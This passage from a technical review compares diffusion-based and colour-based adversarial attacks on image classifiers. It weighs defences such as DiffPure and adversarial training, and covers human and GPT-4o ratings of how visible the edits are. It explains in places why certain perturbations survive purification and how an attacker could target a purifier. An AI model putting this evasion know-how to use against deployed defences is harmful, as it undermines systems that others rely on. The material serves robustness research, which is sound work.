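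Jiang and colleagues reused this test and added a twelfth defence, an adversarially trained ViT-B. The averages were 31.6% for NCF, 57.5% for ACA, and 63.6% and 70.2% for the two versions of APA. They conclude that existing defences remain ineffective against unrestricted attacks, but this conclusion fits the ViT-B less well than the other eleven defences.

### DiffAttack's mixed results

Jianqi Chen and colleagues used Inception-v3, DiffAttack's weakest surrogate, for their defence tests, and they don't report the defended classifiers' accuracy on unaltered photographs. The PerC-AL column gives a rough substitute, because PerC-AL's images hardly transfer at all. All figures show the accuracy remaining after the attack.

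| Defence | PerC-AL | PI-FGSM | NCF | DiffAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HGD, a trained denoiser | 95.6% | 73.4% | 71.1% | 62.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 94.4% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 65.5% |
| NIPS-r3, a 2017 competition entry | 96.7% | 57.2% | 74.6% | 70.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 74.2% | 37.1% | 29.0% | 52.8% |
| Four adversarially trained classifiers | 80.4% | 48.5% | 51.4% | 47.8% |

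DiffAttack is the strongest of the four attacks on HGD, narrowly the strongest on two other rows, and clearly behind on the remaining two. One of those two is randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and takes a vote. NCF reduces its accuracy to 29.0%, while DiffAttack reduces it only to 52.8%. Noise hides fine detail but not an overall change of colour, so a smoothed classifier may rely more on colour than an ordinary one, which would favour NCF. PI-FGSM's patches are also broad enough to remain visible through the noise.

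For the two purification defences, the paper reports only how much accuracy Inception-v3 regains on the cleaned images. DiffAttack has the smallest recovery with both, 2.3 points with NRP and 13.9 with DiffPure, and Jianqi Chen and colleagues take this as proof of robustness. But the attacks differ in accuracy before purification, which is 13.9% for DiffAttack and near zero for PI-FGSM.

| Inception-v3 after purification | S²I-FGSM | PI-FGSM | NCF | DiffAttack |
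|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NRP | 3.2% | 7.7% | 28.4% | 16.2% |
| DiffPure | 47.0% | 21.5% | 32.2% | 27.8% |

PI-FGSM still does more damage than DiffAttack after either purifier, but DiffAttack's effect does persist through purification. DiffPure restores accuracy on PerC-AL's images to 63.6%, so the classifier can do at least that well on purified images, yet DiffPure recovers fewer than half as many of DiffAttack's images.

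### Why some changes survive purification

DiffPure adds noise to the suspect image and then denoises it with a diffusion model. The noise is meant to mask the adversarial change, and the model then fills in what a natural picture would probably have there.

Whether a change drowns depends on its shape as well as its size. Put the colour values on a scale from −1 to 1, so that a change of 16 levels is about 0.125, and suppose that DiffPure mixes the picture at a weight of 0.87 with noise at a weight of 0.5. The change shrinks to 0.11, and at any single pixel the noise is nearly five times as large. If the change is speckle, with its sign varying from pixel to pixel, the denoiser has little chance of telling it from the noise and removes both. If the same change brightens a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, the noise averages out over the 400 pixels to

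$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{400}}=0.025,$$

and the shift of 0.11 stands out at more than four times that level. A brighter patch of snow is also perfectly natural, so the model has no reason to undo it.

Jianqi Chen and colleagues offer a related explanation for DiffAttack. Its images pass through a denoiser before the surrogate classifies them. If denoising removes a change, that change can't raise the classifier's error, so the search doesn't favor it. The changes that remain have survived one denoiser, and many of them will probably survive a second.

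Testing this requires a control, because purification itself causes errors. In the ACA paper, DiffPure raises the error rate on untouched photographs from 6.8% to 15.4%. The error rate reaches 16.1% on photographs that Stable Diffusion has reconstructed without any attack. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues suggest that DiffPure and colour reduction help adversarial images to transfer, since ACA's raw success rate rises from 59.8% to 63.7% with DiffPure. Most of that rise disappears when each result is compared with its own baseline. The table combines the ACA paper's figures with those of Jiang and colleagues, who used the same classifier.

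| Attack from ViT-B | Errors without DiffPure | Errors with DiffPure | Relative loss without | Relative loss with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 6.8% | 15.4% | – | – |
| tAdv (texture) | 17.7% | 21.2% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| SAE (colour) | 25.7% | 39.8% | 20.3% | 28.8% |
| NCF (colour) | 27.4% | 39.6% | 22.1% | 28.6% |
| Diff-PGD with momentum | 32.1% | 27.4% | 27.1% | 14.2% |
| ACA | 59.8% | 63.7% | 56.9% | 57.1% |
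| APA, exact gradient | 72.5% | 71.2% | 70.5% | 66.0% |

DiffPure has no net effect on ACA and slightly weakens APA. It makes the two colour attacks more effective, although they don't use a diffusion model, and halves the effect of Diff-PGD, which does. Passing through a denoiser is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack image to survive purification, at least on this classifier. The breadth of the change seems to matter more. Colour shifts and latent attacks alter whole regions, whereas Diff-PGD starts from small pixel perturbations.

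IDATA fits this pattern, since it confines its changes to the low frequencies of the latent. Yi Pan and colleagues generated adversarial images against Mixer-B, purified them in four ways and tested Mixer-B on the results. After DiffPure, Mixer-B still misclassified 89.6% of IDATA's images, compared with 76.7% for ACA, 69.2% for DiffAttack, 60.8% for cAdv and 47.6% for the pixel attack DI-FGSM. A second diffusion-based purifier, which uses the suspect image to guide the denoising, lowered the error rate for DiffAttack to 56.6%, below cAdv's 59.8%, but only to 88.4% for IDATA.

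These results also lack a control with clean images, and Mixer-B misclassifies 17.5% of the photographs even without an attack or a purifier. In this test, DiffPure reduces DI-FGSM's score by 52.4 points and DiffAttack's by 13.9. The earlier DiffAttack paper reports identical reductions for a different classifier, Inception-v3, so those two entries may have come from that paper.

These tests all favour the defender in one respect, because the attacks do not account for the purifier. An attacker who knew about DiffPure could include it in the search.

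### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts attacked images into the classifier's training data. In the standard version the classifier's weights $\theta$ solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}J(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum finds the worst small pixel change for each photograph, and the outer minimum trains the classifier to withstand it. The formula covers only changes up to $\varepsilon$, so the classifier was not trained on larger ones, such as a green fox or a redrawn patch of snow.

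Most of the adversarially trained classifiers in these papers are versions of Inception from 2018 or earlier. Three of them were trained on pixel perturbations made with other, fixed networks, which is weaker training than the formula describes. Diffusion attacks fool them easily. Using images made to fool Mixer-B, Yi Pan and colleagues found average success rates on four such classifiers of 62.8% for IDATA, 61.0% for ACA, 57.8% for VENOM and 47.5% for DiffAttack. The two colour attacks, cAdv and ReColorAdv, reached 31.7% and 26.3%.

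PI-FGSM scored 21.0%, which probably means it had almost no effect. In the DiffAttack paper, the same four classifiers were still 80.4% accurate on PerC-AL's images, so these classifiers may well get nearly a fifth of unaltered photographs wrong at this picture size. ACA and IDATA score higher on them than on ordinary classifiers, but that could be because they make more errors to begin with, rather than because they are especially vulnerable to diffusion attacks.

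Wang and colleagues claim a further gain for HAM, their multi-step attack, with a success rate more than 10.5% higher on defended classifiers.

Jiang and colleagues added a more recent defence, a ViT-B with convolutional first layers and adversarial training. The results against it are somewhat different.

| Attack from ViT-B | Nine ordinary classifiers | Adversarially trained ViT-B |
|---|---:|---:|
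| No attack | about 7% | 8.4% |
| tAdv | 24.5% | 11.3% |
| Diff-PGD with momentum | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| NCF | 35.4% | 35.8% |
| SAE | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| APA, exact gradient | 74.8% | 42.1% |
| APA, skip gradient | 66.2% | 45.6% |
| ACA | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Training on small pixel changes protects this classifier well against Diff-PGD and tAdv. It removes a large part of APA's advantage, a little of ACA's, and none of the colour attacks'. ACA becomes the strongest attack in the test. APA stays closer to the photograph than ACA, so its changes may resemble those used in training more closely. The surrogate is also a ViT-B, which should make transfer easier, so the protection may be better than measured here.

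Jianqi Chen and colleagues proposed training classifiers on DiffAttack's images and asked whether this could make them more robust without the loss of accuracy on ordinary images that adversarial training usually causes. Such training would take far more computation than training on pixel attacks. DiffAttack takes about 30 seconds per image, so attacking each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images once would take a single graphics card more than a year, and standard adversarial training generates new attacks on every pass through the data.

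The labels are a harder problem. If an attack has turned the red fox into a convincing grey fox, training on that image as "red fox" teaches the classifier a mistake, so someone would have to check at least a sample of the images first. A classifier that resists new DiffAttack images might only have learned to recognise patterns specific to that attack. It should also hold up against ACA and against a colour attack such as NCF, which uses no diffusion model.

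## Do people notice the changes, and does the true label survive?

People usually notice the changes. In the SCOOTER study, 346 participants rated images from six unrestricted attacks, including DiffAttack and ACA, as far less real than ordinary photographs. There is less evidence on whether the true label survives. One small study found that altered photographs nearly always kept their true label and that newly generated pictures lost it more often, but it did not ask people about images from DiffAttack or ACA.

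### How SCOOTER measures visibility

Fazlija and colleagues ran a separate online experiment for each attack, with 50 to 74 participants. Each person rated 100 pictures, one at a time, on a five-point scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Half were real ImageNet photographs and half came from the attack being tested. The software drew both halves at random, so a participant who saw an altered picture might never see the original.

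Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and then pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Fazlija and colleagues edited these practice pictures by hand so that nobody would learn to recognise a particular attack. They also mixed six pictures in with the other 100 to catch people who weren't paying attention.

All six attacks targeted the same classifier, a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4 levels. They started from 2,966 photographs that the classifier labels correctly, each showing only one ImageNet object and no obvious edits such as watermarks. Participants rated only the altered images that fooled the classifier.

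### Why a missing difference proves little

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if altered and real pictures had the same average rating. If the result isn't significant, the two averages may still differ, because a small study can easily miss a large gap. Suppose real pictures score 0.5 points higher, with a standard error of 0.4. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 1.16, so the true gap could exceed one point.

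SCOOTER uses an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption. The null hypothesis is that the averages differ by more than a set tolerance, here 0.2 points:

$$H_0:\quad \mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{altered}}<-0.2\quad\text{or}\quad\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{altered}}>0.2 .$$

The procedure uses a one-sided test against each limit, and researchers can claim equivalence only if both tests are significant. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The small study above fails this check. A larger study with a gap of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.05 passes, because its interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18, even though the difference would be significant in an ordinary test.

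Fazlija and colleagues based the tolerance on their first three experiments. They drew many random groups of 50 participants and found that a group's average rating of real photographs could differ from the overall average by almost 0.2 points. A smaller gap could come from the choice of participants alone.

### The ratings

| Attack | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
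|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SemAdv (SAE) | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

The smallest gap between any attack and real photographs is more than five times the 0.2-point tolerance for equivalence. Fazlija and colleagues treat the failed equivalence tests as evidence that people can see the changes. A failed equivalence test can't show this by itself, just as a failed difference test can't show equality. But the gaps are large enough to show it, and a test for a difference would be overwhelmingly significant.

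Diffusion-based attacks did better on average than colour attacks. But images from SemAdv, a simple colour shift from 2018, looked more real than DiffAttack's and scored slightly higher than ACA's. ACA still has a smaller gap than SemAdv between the ratings of real and altered images, because its participants rated the real photographs lower.

The same thing happened with AdvPP. Participants in these two experiments took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. They seem to have found the edits harder to spot and become more suspicious of every picture. The gap between the ratings of altered and unaltered images is therefore a fairer comparison than the rating of the altered images alone.

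Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success rate doesn't correlate with how real its images look. In the table, however, ranking the attacks by success rate nearly reverses their ranking by realism, with cAdv the main exception. Six attacks are too few to establish a rule, but a trade-off would make sense, because larger changes fool a robust classifier more often and are easier to see. AdvPP may also benefit from selection, since only 241 of its images fooled the classifier and these may come from the photographs that needed the least change.

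A seventh experiment, with 50 more participants, tested GA-DMI-FSA, an attack that builds images using several surrogate models and relies on them transferring to the target classifier. The gap was 1.01, slightly smaller than AdvPP's, but only 108 images, or 3.6%, fooled the classifier.

### What gave the pictures away

Among the colour attacks, SemAdv tended to add greyish tones, cAdv left distinct patches of colour, and NCF often tinted the whole picture strongly.

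DiffAttack mostly altered edges in the background. It also made some textures unnaturally smooth and could badly damage lettering. Some of that damage may come from Stable Diffusion's encoder rather than the attack. Rating photographs that Stable Diffusion had reconstructed without any attack would show how much of DiffAttack's low rating comes from the generator itself.

ACA's images only vaguely resembled the originals. Fazlija and colleagues describe them as entirely new pictures, usually with an abstract-looking main object and much less background detail. AdvPP made subtler changes, mostly sharpening edges and deforming parts of the background.

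### How AdvPP works

AdvPP comes from Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*. They treat an adversarial image as a random draw from a product of two distributions:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{vic}}(x)\,p_{\text{dis}}(x),\qquad p_{\text{vic}}(x)\propto e^{-c\,f(x)} .$$

The function $f$ is low when the classifier gives a wrong answer, and $c$ sets the strength of the attack. The distribution $p_{\text{dis}}$ is high for pictures that resemble the original photograph. If this distribution is a Gaussian centred on the photograph, it penalises squared pixel distance, as a conventional attack might.

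AdvPP replaces the Gaussian with a diffusion model fine-tuned on the one photograph. Under such a model, a slight change in how the fox's fur lies can be far more probable than a change of the same size that turns its ears purple. The attack then denoises a picture with this model and shifts each step towards misclassification, much as AdvDiff does. Unlike AdvDiff, it computes the gradient at an estimate of the finished image. APA later used a similar idea.

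Zhang and colleagues showed people an original image beside its altered version and asked which one a computer had modified. If the two were indistinguishable, people would choose wrongly half the time. When $c$ increased from 5 to 20, AdvPP's success rate against an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 84.5% to 91.3%, but people's error rate fell from 31.2% to 25.4%, so the stronger attack was more visible. For the colour attacks, the error rates were 16.9% for cAdv, 11.2% for ACE, 6.7% for ColorFool and 2.6% for NCF.

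### Automatic scores can reward a visible edit

No-reference scores rate a picture without comparing it with an original. NIMA, for example, is a network trained on people's ratings of photographs. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues rated ACA's images with NIMA and four similar scores, and the images scored higher than the untouched photographs on all five. On NIMA, ACA's images averaged 5.54, ColorFool's 5.24, the originals 5.15 and NCF's 4.96.

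Chen and colleagues attribute the higher scores partly to the training collections, which are often about aesthetics and include retouched photographs, so an edit that makes a picture more attractive can raise its score. Softer light and a smoother background might improve the fox's NIMA score and also reveal that someone has altered the photograph. Chen and colleagues also credit Stable Diffusion's image quality, but passing a photograph through the generator is not enough to raise the score. Their reconstructions without an attack score 5.15, the same as the originals, and the rise appears only when ACA changes the latent.

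People can find a picture attractive and still rate it as modified, so a higher NIMA score than the original's doesn't show that the change is invisible. This would explain how ACA's images can score higher than the originals on NIMA and still get −1.16 in SCOOTER.

Fazlija and colleagues ranked the six attacks on eight automatic measures and combined the ranks into a single score. NCF came first with 31 of a possible 40 points, although people rated it worst, and ACA came last with 11. One of the measures, a version of FID that uses a newer feature network, ranked the attacks in exactly the reverse order of their human ratings.

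Much of the reversal may come from how the comparison was designed. Seven of the eight measures compare a set of altered images with all 2,966 real photographs, but each set contains only the images that fooled the classifier. NCF's set covers 92% of the photographs, while AdvPP's covers only 8%. A nearly complete set will resemble the full collection more closely even if its colours are odd, and FID-type distances also tend to be higher for small sets. Comparing each set with its own originals would remove most of the larger sets' advantage.

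The eighth measure, TOPIQ, does compare each picture with its original. Fazlija and colleagues tested it and 14 others of this kind, including LPIPS and PSNR, against the human ratings of individual pictures. TOPIQ did best overall, but its rank correlation with the ratings was only 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and at most 0.14 for the other four attacks. The low LPIPS scores of SCA and APA are therefore only weak evidence that viewers won't notice the edits.

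### Can a vision-language model replace the raters?

Fazlija and colleagues gave the same rating scale and similar instructions to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. It rated one image per request. Rating one image for each of the 2,966 photographs would cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a study with people.

| Attack | Mean rating by people | Mean rating by GPT-4o | Share GPT-4o rated negative |
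|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SemAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% |

GPT-4o gave 96% of the real photographs a positive rating, so it rarely raised false alarms. It detected about nine in ten images from four of the attacks, but missed more than a third of ACA's images and most of AdvPP's. On average, it rated AdvPP's images as real, while people did not.

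The model is therefore useful as a first screen. Researchers can skip the human study and improve the attack if the model flags most of its images, but they still need to ask people if it doesn't. Newer models may catch more, but they would also need to be compared with human ratings.

### Limits of the SCOOTER results

The attacks may have needed larger changes to fool the robust classifier than to fool an ordinary one. In Zhang and colleagues' test, AdvPP fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 at least 84.5% of the time, but SCOOTER's robust version only 8% of the time. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the robust classifier may explain why NCF's and cAdv's changes look more pronounced in SCOOTER than in the original papers.

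To check whether this choice drove their findings, they tested the same images on four ordinary classifiers. They found almost no correlation between how real an image looked and how many of the four it fooled. This check is inconclusive because every image was still built against the robust classifier. The pair test is more informative because Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, and people still identified NCF's image 97% of the time. NCF's changes are thus easy to see even without a robust target, at least beside the original. It remains unclear whether using a robust target drove the findings for DiffAttack and ACA.

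SCOOTER's participants were also looking for edits. The job advertisement included the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?", correct answers counted towards a leaderboard, and the instructions were to mark unusual colouring as a modification. The ratings therefore show what people can detect when they try. This matters if a human moderator checks the images, but less if nobody is suspicious, because a casual viewer might notice nothing.

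The entry test favoured people who are good at spotting edits, though this probably had little effect. In the cAdv experiment, adding seven people who got only four of the six practice pairs right changed the average for altered images from −1.67 to −1.65. Participants were young, with a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented.

Resolution could have been another clue for participants. The real photographs kept their original dimensions, while DiffAttack worked at 224 by 224 pixels and AdvPP at 256 by 256, so the altered pictures may have looked blurrier on screen.

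SCOOTER's ratings cover only three diffusion attacks, which is a small sample. They leave out SCA, APA, ObjectAdv, HAM and IDATA, several of which stay closer to the original photograph than ACA by automatic measures.

### Noticing an edit is not losing the label

SCOOTER's participants never named the object, so their ratings don't show whether its true label was still correct. A red fox with badly smoothed fur looks edited but is still a red fox. An attack that turns it into a grey fox changes the correct label, even if the picture looks real.

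In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023) asked people to name the object. Their attack, ScoreAG, steers a diffusion model towards a wrong label at each denoising step and can also pull the result towards a given photograph. Sixty people sorted 200 pictures into the ten CIFAR-10 categories, with an option for "other" or "don't know". The table shows how often the majority answer was correct.

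| Pictures (50 of each) | Classifier correct | People correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real photographs | 98% | 100% |
| Altered photographs | 2% | 94% |
| Generated without an attack | 94% | 94% |
| Generated with an attack | 0% | 70% |

Three of 50 altered photographs no longer matched their labels. Among newly generated pictures, 15 labels were wrong with the attack and three without it. The attack may not have caused all the extra errors. Kollovieh and colleagues kept only generated pictures that the classifier got wrong, and pictures that the generator had drawn badly were more likely to be among them.

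The 94% for altered photographs is probably too high for ImageNet. CIFAR-10's categories are broad, such as "dog", "ship" and "truck", so an animal can change a great deal before its label becomes wrong. Kollovieh and colleagues avoided collections with finer categories because only experts can tell many of those categories apart. ScoreAG's changes were also modest in this test, with an average $L_2$ size of 0.68, only 36% above the usual limit for a pixel attack on CIFAR-10. The test used 50 pictures, so the true rate could plausibly be between 84% and 98%.

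In a study of handwritten digits, Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to find digits with changed labels among images from AdvDiff and from the older GAN attack of Song and colleagues. They report that such digits were harder to identify among AdvDiff's images. This favours AdvDiff only if fewer labels had changed, but it could also mean that the changes were subtler.

Zhang and colleagues had five people name the digits in 1,800 images from a version of their method without a diffusion model, and they gave the original digit for 92.6% of the images. The researchers had tuned every attack to keep about 90% of the labels, so this rate doesn't show how well the method preserves labels, but the tuning makes the comparison between attacks much fairer. At roughly equal label survival, their method fooled an unseen version of the classifier, trained without adversarial examples, on 61.4% of the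 images, compared with 15% to 17% for three other attacks.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, also covered ImageNet. They used a genetic algorithm to change a generator's latent until the classifier failed. Their 364 human assessors distinguished pictures that showed a different category from the intended one and pictures that showed no recognisable category. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Stable Diffusion produced up to 80% more usable pictures with the right label than older kinds of generator. This figure compares generators and doesn't measure the share of labels that survived. The pictures were also new, so they have the same label problem as any attack that doesn't start from a photograph.

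### Robust classifiers may put labels at greater risk

To fool a robust classifier, an attack may have to change an image enough that people also see a different category. Zhang and colleagues sampled digits from $p_{\text{vic}}$ alone, so that only the classifier shaped them. An ordinary classifier produced indistinct shapes, while an adversarially trained one produced clear digits of the target category. An attack that pushes a robust classifier from "red fox" towards "kit fox" may therefore add real features of a kit fox to the image.

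*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites a human study by Riccio and Tonella, which found that artificial inputs that made a system fail were more likely to be invalid if the system was of high quality. An attack's success against a strong classifier, such as SCOOTER's ResNet-50, is therefore a reason to check labels more carefully.

ACA is the attack that most needs a check on whether the true label survives. Of the ACA images that participants rated in SCOOTER, 53% fooled all four ordinary classifiers as well as the robust one. The figure was 17% for DiffAttack and at most about 5% for the other attacks. ACA's images may transfer well between classifiers, or ACA may have changed the object in some of them. Fazlija and colleagues have published the images, so other researchers could show these to people and ask whether the original label, the classifier's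 answer or neither fits. They would also need to show the original photographs as a control, since many people can't tell a red fox from a kit fox in any picture.
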